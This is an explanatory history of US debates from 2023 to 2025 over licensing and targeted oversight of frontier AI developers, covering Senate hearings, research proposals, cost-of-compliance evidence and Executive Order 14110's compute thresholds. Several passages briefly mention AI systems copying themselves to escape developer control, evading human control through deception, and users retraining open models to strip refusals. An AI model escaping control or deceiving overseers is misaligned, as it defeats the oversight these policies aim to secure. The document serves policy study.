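# Centralised versus competitive AI regulation in the United States, 2023 to 2025: whether oversight should target a few frontier developers

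## What was in dispute, and who was on each side

From 2023 to 2025, American legislators, officials, companies and campaigners argued over how government should oversee the most capable AI systems. One side wanted to supervise the few companies building them closely, through licences, reporting duties and safety rules. The other wanted models that anyone could download and a market that new companies could enter, and preferred antitrust enforcement, publicly funded computing and no requirement for prior approval. Congress passed no general AI statute, so the two sides fought mostly over executive orders, state bills and federal agency programmes. Both sides included large AI companies and people mainly concerned with national security.

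### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. In pretraining, the first stage, engineers run vast amounts of text, and often images and computer code, through a neural network that predicts each next fragment from what came before. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to reduce the error. This takes thousands of specialised chips and usually months. The resulting model can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly, so the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, human judgements of competing answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Most of a model's refusals, such as refusing to help with a weapon, come from this later stage.

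Policymakers often measure the effort of training a model by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, above which a legal duty applies. Some laws instead use an entity-based trigger, where the duty depends on what a company is or how much it spends.

A developer can keep a trained model's weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. Or it can publish them as open weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Users can then train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by more than two hundred companies in defence of open models, concedes that modified versions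 are hard to trace or reverse.

Few organisations can pay to train a frontier model. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new version in the billions of dollars. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts only a handful of companies that can afford it, including OpenAI (with Microsoft), Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A newcomer also needs scarce chips, cloud infrastructure, data, skilled staff and a route to customers. The market was therefore concentrated before any regulator acted, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that rising costs alone could limit frontier training to very few developers.

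Developers have ways to avoid this expense. In distillation, they train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance in July 2026.

### Three questions in one word

People who call a policy "centralised" may mean any of three things, and it helps to ask about each separately.

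One dispute was whether only a few organisations should build frontier models. The extreme version is a single government project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines this option for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. It cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A milder version would accept the few companies already building frontier models and discourage others from joining them.

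One dispute was over targeted oversight, in which rules apply only to frontier developers, meaning those with the largest or most capable models. A legislature can adopt this approach without wanting to keep the number of developers small.

One dispute was whether a single national authority should make the rules or whether state laws should be allowed to differ. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, determines who makes the rules but not how strict they are. People who want very little regulation have also sought it.

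In practice, a policy can centralise oversight without limiting the number of developers. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 a single American standards body with rules for frontier models only. He would admit any organisation whose models meet the body's benchmarks, with no cap on the number of developers. Below, "centralised approach" means policy that accepts or seeks a small number of developers working under close government supervision. "Competitive approach" means policy that prioritises the ability of new firms and open models to enter the market.

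Targeted oversight causes the most confusion, because the same threshold can be accurately described as an exemption for small firms and as a barrier to their growth. Suppose a law requires safety tests and reports from anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Supporters point out that a start-up using a hundredth of that is exempt. Opponents point out that if the start-up grows past the threshold, it takes on duties that its largest rivals already handle with established legal and security teams. Hassabis stresses that his plan would exempt start-ups and universities with lesser models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), reporting on his plan and two similar ones, observed that start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* similarly attacked New York's RAISE Act, a bill aimed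 at large developers, as a threat to the next generation of builders.

Which effect is larger depends on what the rule requires. Writing and publishing a safety plan costs little compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Having to obtain permission is a greater burden, because investors must allow for delay and refusal as well as fees. As chips and methods improve, a fixed compute threshold also comes within reach of smaller firms that its drafters meant to exempt.

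### The case for a few supervised developers

Safety advocates and the heads of several laboratories are the main supporters of oversight aimed at frontier developers. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI recommended licences for powerful models. Axios reported that by July 2026 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted outside testing of frontier models before release.

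Supporters of targeting a few frontier developers argue that governments can readily detect frontier training runs, which need large clusters of specialised chips. These chips are hard to hide, easy to count and available from very few suppliers. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) aims to spread training among smaller actors, but it accepts that these properties make compute a powerful tool for regulators. Supporters also argue that a small inspectorate can monitor five companies closely but not five thousand. They consider oversight more urgent when developers release open weights, because a regulator that discovers a dangerous ability after publication cannot withdraw the model.

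The other half of the argument is that the laboratories are racing each other. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows alone loses customers and staff to the rest, so each continues. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described industry leaders as coming to agree on this view of their position. An agreement among a few parties is easier to reach and verify than one among many.

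Having few frontier projects has not been enough to prevent a race, though. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* put the number at perhaps four in 2025, and a year later Hassabis still described the field as being in an intense commercial and geopolitical race. The argument therefore requires either an authority that can hold every developer to the same pace or a merger into one project, in which case everything would depend on that project's caution. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the status quo. Controls on compute may also become less effective. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), training across scattered machines could give many more actors access to advanced systems, with no clear way to oversee them.

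Not everyone worried about safety wants AI development left to a few supervised developers. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, in which over 50,000 people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public consents. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Bullock propose that government acquire expertise, reporting channels and whistleblower protections now, and postpone heavier rules until the need is clear.

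### The case for many developers

The opposing camp consists mostly of venture investors, open-source developers and companies that build on other firms' models. They hold that control of frontier AI by a few companies is itself a risk to safety as well as to prices. The signatories of Microsoft's letter argued that a few closed models create single points of failure and can go wrong in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas open models let a wide community find flaws and build safeguards. In Konwinski's words, "Safety is error correction." On this view, medicine and aviation became safer because many competent people could challenge each other's work in public, which researchers cannot do if they must join a secretive laboratory to work at the frontier.

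The political version of the argument is about domination. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He argued that wide access would likewise let people and institutions check each other in cybersecurity and business.

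The lawyer example works because both sides in litigation use the same tool on the same terms. Biology may lack that symmetry, as Amodei had argued in July in an Anthropic statement on the open-weights letter. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence against it takes years to manufacture and distribute even in the best case. The camps probably disagree most deeply about whether broad access favours attackers or defenders. The answer may be different for software, which defenders can sometimes patch in hours, than for disease.

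Some advocates of competition accept that it carries risks. Frazier (2026), a law scholar at the University of Texas, grants in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* that having many laboratories at the frontier may make loss of control, or the theft of model weights, more likely. He prefers that risk to what he regards as certain stagnation. His main precedent is Western Union's hold on the American telegraph, when a ten-word message cost 38 cents in the United States and a twenty-word message cost 25 cents in England. The comparison is weak evidence for competition, because the British Post Office had run the telegraph as a state monopoly since 1870, but it does support the narrower point that a dominant private firm can serve the public badly.

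Antitrust and civil-society critics share the fear of concentration but distrust the investors' remedy. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, whom Frazier quotes, warns that the same companies are coming to own the infrastructure, the technology and its applications. Someone who holds this view will favour antitrust enforcement and public computing. Neil Chilson (2025), by contrast, told a House subcommittee that policymakers can best expand competition by removing old regulatory barriers and resisting new ones. Civil-society critics also doubt that firms which speak of empowerment will deliver it. Roy Austin (2026), a former vice president of civil rights at Meta, wondered in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* which Mark Zuckerberg had written the company's text.

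### National security on both sides

National security advocates agree that the United States must stay ahead of China but disagree about how. Those who favour containment want to deny China advanced chips and model weights, and to stop it from distilling American models. In testimony for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, Mahmood (2026) described an illicit Chinese campaign to acquire American AI capabilities. Amodei has similar priorities. He wants to block sales of powerful chips to China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He opposes a ban on open-weight models as a category.

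Those who want to spread the technology argue that if American models are expensive or subject to sudden restriction, the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones. A U.S. Senate letter (2026) made this case after the administration suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026, and warned that developers, customers and allies would plan around the uncertainty. The two positions are partly compatible, because the United States can deny China chips and still sell models everywhere else. They conflict over American open-weight models, which Chinese laboratories can download as easily as American ones.

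### Regulatory capture and the bootleggers

Opponents of the centralised approach most often object that it risks regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry, or part of it, shapes the rules to its own advantage. Capture does not require bribery. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), policymakers who know that they lack expertise seek it from dominant companies, which have an interest in the outcome. The paper says AI is especially prone to capture because innovation is rapid, the industry has better information than regulators, and resources are concentrated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture could also come from outside the AI industry, since lawyers, health-care providers, universities and media companies, whose livelihoods AI may threaten, would press a central regulator to protect them.

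The best-known version of the charge borrows from a 1983 theory by the economist Bruce Yandle. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* tried to explain why industries sometimes defended costly regulations and even feared their repeal. His example was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it on moral grounds, and bootleggers support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content because it is simple to administer.

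Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory to AI in June 2023, changing its example to Prohibition, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm he co-founded. In his version, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were those who stood to profit from restrictions. Andreessen wrote that the bootleggers win, and cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a banking reform after which the largest banks grew even larger. A month later, he said more bluntly on a podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", safe from start-ups and open source (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*).

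Andreessen's banking example is weaker than he suggested. The number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so their consolidation after 2010 is little evidence of the statute's effect. The theory also applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups and who sat on the board of Meta, which published open weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first signatories of the 2026 letter sold access to a closed frontier model. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God*, which was sympathetic to them, called signing "a selfish act" that happened to serve consumers as well. Andreessen himself granted that motives do not settle the matter and that the arguments need an answer on their merits. A bootlegger's support does not make a Sunday closing law bad policy, but it is a reason to check who asked for each rule, who drafted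 it and whose costs it raised.

### The manifestos of July 2026

The camps were still recognisable three years after Andreessen's essay. Hassabis published his plan for a standards body on 14 July 2026. The open-weights letter followed ten days later, and the Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang promoted it while Washington considered restrictions on Chinese open models. Amodei replied on 27 July. On 28 July Zuckerberg argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for putting superintelligence in everyone's hands. The same day, employees of the frontier laboratories released "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures, including Amodei's.

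The sides partly overlapped. OpenAI, which sells closed models, signed the open-weights letter, and Altman said that its researchers had helped to shape the pacing statement. Amodei agreed with much of the open-weights letter but did not sign it. The three executives who wanted frontier rules differed over who should enforce them, and Axios compared each proposal to an existing body. It likened Amodei's to the Federal Aviation Administration, as he wanted a federal agency able to block a release from the first day. It likened Hassabis's to the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers, with reviews voluntary at the start. It likened Altman's to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as he proposed a US-led international forum to certify companies and countries.

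## The 2023 proposals to license frontier developers

In 2023, Sam Altman proposed to the United States Senate much the same idea that Amodei proposed three years later, a federal agency that could block a model's release. Licensing here means requiring government permission before training or releasing a model.

### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Altman testified to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He appeared alongside Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a critic of the industry, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The session ran for nearly three hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023). Hendrix published a rush record of it, *Transcript* (2023),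 the same day. The mood was friendly, and Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness to propose two or three rules. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. The agency would enforce safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release. One example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit the results, so that neither the company nor the agency was the only judge.

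Such a plan must define which models require a licence. When Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked where to set the threshold, Altman said that the amount of computing would be the easiest test, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a test of what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that existing models did not call for a licensing agency, but that systems approaching AGI would. In written answers after the hearing, Altman (2023) suggested that licensees might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security. He left open how to define the models and how to spare smaller firms unnecessary burdens.

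Marcus wanted something closer to drug regulation. Before releasing a product to about 100 million people, a developer would have to make a safety case to outside scientists that its benefits outweighed its harms. An agency would then monitor the product in use and could recall it. Marcus's requirement depended on the number of users, whereas Altman's depended on the model's capability. Marcus's review would therefore have covered a modest chatbot with a very large audience, but might not have covered a very capable model with a few hundred users.

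Montgomery opposed regulating the technology itself. In written testimony, Montgomery (2023) compared AI to a wrench, which can assemble a desk or an airplane, though the rules for each depend on its use. IBM called this approach "precision regulation", with strict rules for AI in credit, housing or employment decisions and light ones for a restaurant recommendation. She held this position less firmly under questioning. She told Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina that she did not think a new agency was necessary, but that some tools might need a licence. Later she agreed with Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey that she could imagine the need for a specialised agency.

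Senator Peter Welch of Vermont asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman replied that it might slow American companies while China advanced, and might impose burdens that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. He thought regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Marcus raised the risk of regulatory capture, describing rules that achieve little except to keep small players out. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that he would rather let injured people sue.

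Outside the hearing, critics made the charge of regulatory capture against Altman's own proposal. According to Mammoth Times, he replied that capture is bad, that regulation should start above a capability threshold, and that the government should leave open-source models and small start-ups alone. One critic answered that even if Altman's motives were noble, companies large enough to comply would take advantage of the licence.

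Altman's reply does not help a firm that grows past the threshold, and he had acknowledged at the hearing that few would. When Booker asked whether he worried about corporate concentration, Altman said that only a small number of companies had the resources to train true frontier models. He saw danger in that, but also a benefit, because the government would have fewer companies to watch closely.

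### The regime in *Frontier AI Regulation*

In July 2023, twenty-four researchers published a much fuller design, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). They came from universities, think tanks, a law firm, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defined frontier models more narrowly than most people do, as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

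Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other software. First, abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, and users keep discovering new ones after release. Second, developers cannot reliably stop people from getting round a model's safeguards. Third, models can spread beyond their developers' control. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on application, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. A developer may therefore learn of a dangerous ability only after it has lost control of the copies. They concluded that oversight must begin before release, and perhaps before training.

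The proposed regime starts with safety standards, because a regulator cannot enforce safety until someone has defined it. Developers, academics and civil society would work out the tests together, with government support. At a minimum, developers would test each model for dangerous abilities and check whether it reliably does what its users intend. They would also let outside experts examine the model, and would repeat the assessment when new information arrived.

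The result would determine how the developer could release the model:

- If a severe risk was extremely unlikely, the developer could release the model without further restriction.
- If the assessment was inconclusive, the developer would watch the model closely for a period such as twelve months.
- If a model had some severely dangerous uses and some safe ones, the developer would add safeguards such as identity checks on customers. The example was an assistant that could help to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them.
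- If no safeguard could reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer would withhold the model and consider deleting it.

The next part is registration and reporting, which a regulator needs in order to know who is training which models. Developers would disclose information about their models and training, auditors would inspect them, and the law would protect employees who reported dangers.

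Anderljung and colleagues describe three approaches to enforcement, from least to most strict. The first is voluntary self-certification, which they thought insufficient for frontier models. Under the second, a supervisory authority can publish the names of offenders, fine them or bar them from the market, but only after they have broken a rule. The third is licensing, which requires a company to get permission beforehand. A licence to deploy a model would resemble the approval of a new drug. A licence to develop one would apply earlier, because thieves can steal a model before its release and a company can use a powerful model internally without ever selling it. To get a development licence, a company might have to secure its model's weights against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks of each training run in advance. American law already imposes controls at this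 stage in other fields. Testing an experimental aircraft requires a special certificate, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licences appropriate only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other tools looked inadequate. They wrote that imposing licences on the systems of 2023 could create burdens disproportionate to the risk.

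The proposals also did not settle which developers a licence should cover. One option was to cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer can calculate training compute in advance, and it roughly tracks the developer's ability to pay for compliance. The proposals acknowledged two defects in this threshold. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly capable models. Someone could also download an open-weight model trained below the threshold and train it further until the total compute exceeded it.

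Anderljung and colleagues themselves raised objections to licensing in their paper. They warned that licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them, that governments could abuse the power to constrain AI, and that regulators who depend on industry for expertise could come to favour it. They proposed powers to act against abuses of market dominance, subsidies for smaller organisations' compliance costs, and waiting periods before officials could take jobs with companies they had regulated. These remedies would each have needed their own legislation or funding, and a legislature could easily have adopted licensing without them.

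### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

On 8 September 2023, Hawley and the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, announced a framework for legislation, a short outline that was not yet a bill (Inside Privacy, 2023). The text from Blumenthal's office covered companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and companies developing models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Both would register with a new independent oversight body.

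To hold a licence, a company would have to provide information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The licensing body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff were meant to limit regulatory capture. The proposal also reflected Hawley's preference for lawsuits, as it would let private citizens sue AI companies for certain harms.

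The senators' framework was broader than the researchers' proposal. It named a model already on sale, whereas Anderljung and colleagues thought it was too early to license the systems of the day. It set no compute threshold and did not exempt small firms, so it could have covered very small makers of facial recognition software. Only the half of the framework that dealt with general-purpose models was targeted oversight.

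The outline also left unclear how hard a licence would be to get. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the plan, took it to mean that developers of GPT-4-class models would have to apply for and receive a licence (*Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*). Hawley had told Axios that summer that he had in mind something closer to disclosure, with some guardrails. He said a regime so onerous that only the largest companies could comply would defeat the purpose.

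Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, supported the framework. Its president, Smith (2023), told the subcommittee four days after the announcement that the licensing plan struck a sensible balance, though many details remained. Microsoft had already proposed licences for "highly capable" models, with compute as a temporary measure of capability. Its support fits the bootleggers theory, under which a market leader would endorse such a rule. But the framework would also have exposed Microsoft to lawsuits, which companies don't usually seek as a way to protect their market.

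### Models and their uses

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote the most developed reply to the licensing proposals, having earlier commented on Anderljung and colleagues' ideas. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, cannot be made impossible to misuse. A developer could therefore satisfy a safety regulator only by keeping the weights private and giving the public a restricted service. People inside the company could still retrain the full model, study its workings and use it to build a better one, while their customers could not. If AI became very powerful, those with full access would gain power over those without it, and a licensing board would decide who was allowed to catch up.

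Howard wanted the law to regulate how AI is used. Companies would be responsible for high-risk applications, disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and pay for the harm they caused. He argued that a model cannot hurt anyone until someone uses it, so developing one "cannot be a harmful activity".

That last step is the weakest in Howard's argument, because rules on use can bind a hospital or a bank but will not deter a criminal with a stolen copy. He expected people to steal the weights through bribery and blackmail. If he was right, developers needed security duties during training, which were among the conditions that Anderljung and colleagues proposed for a development licence. Howard also advised waiting, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, but progress since then has made that forecast a poor basis for delay.

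Howard was more persuasive about open weights. Anyone can retrain a published model, so its developer can never give the same assurances as the operator of a closed service. A strict safety licence would therefore forbid open-weight frontier models in practice. Frontier development would be concentrated even without a licence because of its cost, which Howard put at around $100 million for GPT-4. But a licence could have stopped the release of strong models that outsiders can build on, which is one of the few things that reduce that concentration. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which published open models, told Axios that the company was wary of drawing a line that let a handful of firms continue cutting-edge research and shut out everyone else. He wanted the government first to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, to work out how to measure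 risk.

Google and IBM preferred existing agencies to a new one. IBM told the White House that the government should empower "every agency to be an AI agency". A drug regulator already understands medicine and a banking regulator already understands credit, so each can act sooner than an agency that Congress has yet to create. But a general-purpose model belongs to no sector until someone applies it, and at the May hearing Senator Christopher Coons of Delaware said that the existing bodies lacked both resources and legal powers. IBM later argued, in a statement that IT-Online carried, that licensing risked regulatory capture, would raise costs for smaller and open-source developers, and would "cement the market power of a few players". IBM had its own stake in this, since it sold AI to businesses and was not competing with OpenAI at the frontier, so a frontier licence offered it no advantage.

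Some critics feared that a licence would demand too little. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wanted limits on police use of AI and on biometric data, according to a report that the institute reposted. In an April 2023 brief on the EU's planned AI Act, the institute had warned that narrow methods of evaluation could reduce oversight of general-purpose models to a box-ticking exercise. Licensing could have the same result, since a company might pass a test that it had helped to write and then sell its product with the government's apparent approval.

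Supporters of licensing had only a partial answer. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that tests for dangerous abilities were at an early stage, and they asked for auditors with enough access, money and time, because a shallow audit gives false assurance. At the hearing, Blumenthal drew on his two decades as Connecticut's attorney general to make a similar point. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles around 'em" if the agencies lacked scientific expertise. In 2023 these limits were a good reason to build up testing before making a licence depend on it.

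### Who bears the cost of compliance

The economic objection to licensing is that compliance costs protect incumbents. It applies most clearly to fixed costs, which do not grow with a firm's sales. Suppose compliance requires staff, lawyers and auditors who together cost $2 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a firm with annual revenue of $10 million, but 0.02% for a firm with $10 billion. If the smaller firm's profit margin was below 20% before this expense, it must raise prices, find new investors or close.

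The example assumes that the law covers the $10 million firm, which a high compute threshold would exclude. For a developer that spends $100 million on a training run, $2 million in compliance costs would add 2% to the cost of the run. But the Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have covered a facial recognition company with revenue of $10 million, so the example's calculation would apply to it. California and New York later addressed this problem by exempting smaller companies from their heaviest duties.

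A firm near the frontier could lose more money to delay than to paperwork. Suppose a start-up spends $20 million a month on salaries and rented chips and waits three months for permission to release its only model. The wait costs $60 million, thirty times the yearly compliance bill, while a larger rival keeps earning money from its other products. Nobody in 2023 could say how large this effect would be, because none of the proposals specified how long a review would take.

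Another large technology regulation, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 25 May 2018 to almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, on more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of these suppliers for EU visitors by 15%. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining relative share. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded, but the effect persisted among advertising suppliers, the category that regulators scrutinised most.

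*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. It also estimated that the regulation would reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run, leaving aside any gain in privacy, using a model of how apps enter the market and how consumers choose among them. The app figures are harder to interpret than the website figures because the rule applied to the whole European market at once, so there is no unaffected group of European apps for comparison, and because a count of departures does not distinguish abandoned apps from promising new businesses.

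Both studies support the claim that a rule covering every firm can drive out small ones. They are much weaker evidence about a licence for a few frontier developers, since such a licence would exempt nearly all the firms that the GDPR affected. It might help firms just below the threshold by raising only their larger competitors' costs.

The website study suggests that licensing could also hurt developers who are exempt from it. Websites, not regulators, dropped the small suppliers, presumably because large ones seemed safer to deal with. A hospital or bank might likewise insist on a licensed model, and an exempt developer would then lose customers without breaking any rule. Evidence from the GDPR does not cover what happens when a government delays or refuses a product, because companies did not need its permission to launch one. The evidence is therefore strong against the senators' proposal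 to license small makers of high-risk software, but weak against a licence with a high compute threshold.

### Why Congress passed no licensing bill

On the day of the hearing, there was no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, but he and Hawley did not introduce a bill requiring evaluations of frontier models until September 2025.

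Licensing had support in Washington, and not only from companies. The executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. But supporters disagreed about what licensing should involve. Altman wanted licences for future systems, the senators' outline named GPT-4, and Hawley described something close to disclosure. Nobody had a definition of the models to be covered that could go into a statute. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, argued within days of Altman's testimony that his proposal was not ready.

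The industry was also split, and other senators offered companies alternatives. In a statement published by Senator Thune's office, IBM's vice chairman praised a separate bipartisan bill from 2023 for treating open-source and proprietary AI evenly. In spring 2024, four more senators proposed federal oversight of only the largest models, to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. They had not yet decided between a new agency and a coordinating body, and were still asking for public comments (Senator Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

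Only the Senate's leaders could have forced a choice among these plans. The group of four senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer issued a framework in May 2024 but left most of the drafting to the committees. National Journal accurately headlined its report *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*. Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, which many companies said they wanted, so its failure to act on AI needs no special explanation. Disagreement over the purpose of a licence did make that failure more likely.

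The September 2025 bill was far more specific than the 2023 outline. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), it would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Department of Energy would test these models, and developers could not deploy them commercially until they met the safety criteria. A company that deployed a model without taking part would pay $1 million a day. Hawley and Blumenthal had dropped facial recognition and set a compute threshold, which answered much of the complaint about small firms. But by then the White House opposed new burdens on AI companies, and Altman had turned against prior approval. The federal government began reviewing frontier models before release in 2026 without a licensing statute, under a programme that officials called voluntary but critics regarded as licensing.

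## The 2023 executive order and its computing threshold

On 30 October 2023, seven weeks after Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework and while Congress was considering licences, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The Federal Register published the order as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Section 4.2 required the developers of very large models to report to the government but did not require them to ask permission.

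### What developers had to report

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts to make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

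The companies had to report on:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Heim and Koessler point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that the order did not itself require testing or security measures, but that a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible to its regulator.

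Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will have dangerous abilities, so the order also set computing thresholds. Until Commerce chose its own technical conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that Anderljung and colleagues had listed as an option three months earlier. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and total capacity, even if they were not training a model.

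The 10^26 figure is a total number of operations, while 10^20 is a speed in operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. At 40% of that speed, which is more realistic, it would take about a month. Heim and Koessler put the top speed of Nvidia's A100 chip at 312 trillion operations per second, so a cluster at the reporting threshold would contain about 320,000 A100s.

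These duties were much lighter than the licences that Altman and the senators had proposed. Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to stop a model's release, even if the company reported that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. A developer of open weights could comply by reporting that it had published them, and the order left possible restrictions on such models to a separate study. This oversight was targeted, but it did not limit how many companies could build frontier models.

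### The Defense Production Act and the proposed rule

A president needs a statute to impose duties on private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president demand information about industries that support the national defence. That power suited a requirement that companies report information, but it would have been a poor basis for requiring them to obtain a licence.

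Commerce gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent rule, set out in the Federal Register (2024), under which the process would have worked as follows:

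1. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it planned within six months to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a large cluster.
2. BIS would send questions on training, weights, test results and other safety matters, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. BIS could ask for clarification, with seven days for each reply.
4. A company with no further plans would confirm this each quarter, and could stop after seven quarters in a row.

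The rule differed from the order in some details. It raised the networking speed that defined a large cluster and no longer required all the machines to be in one data centre. It also counted fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining, towards the 10^26 total. BIS planned to handle biological models in a separate survey.

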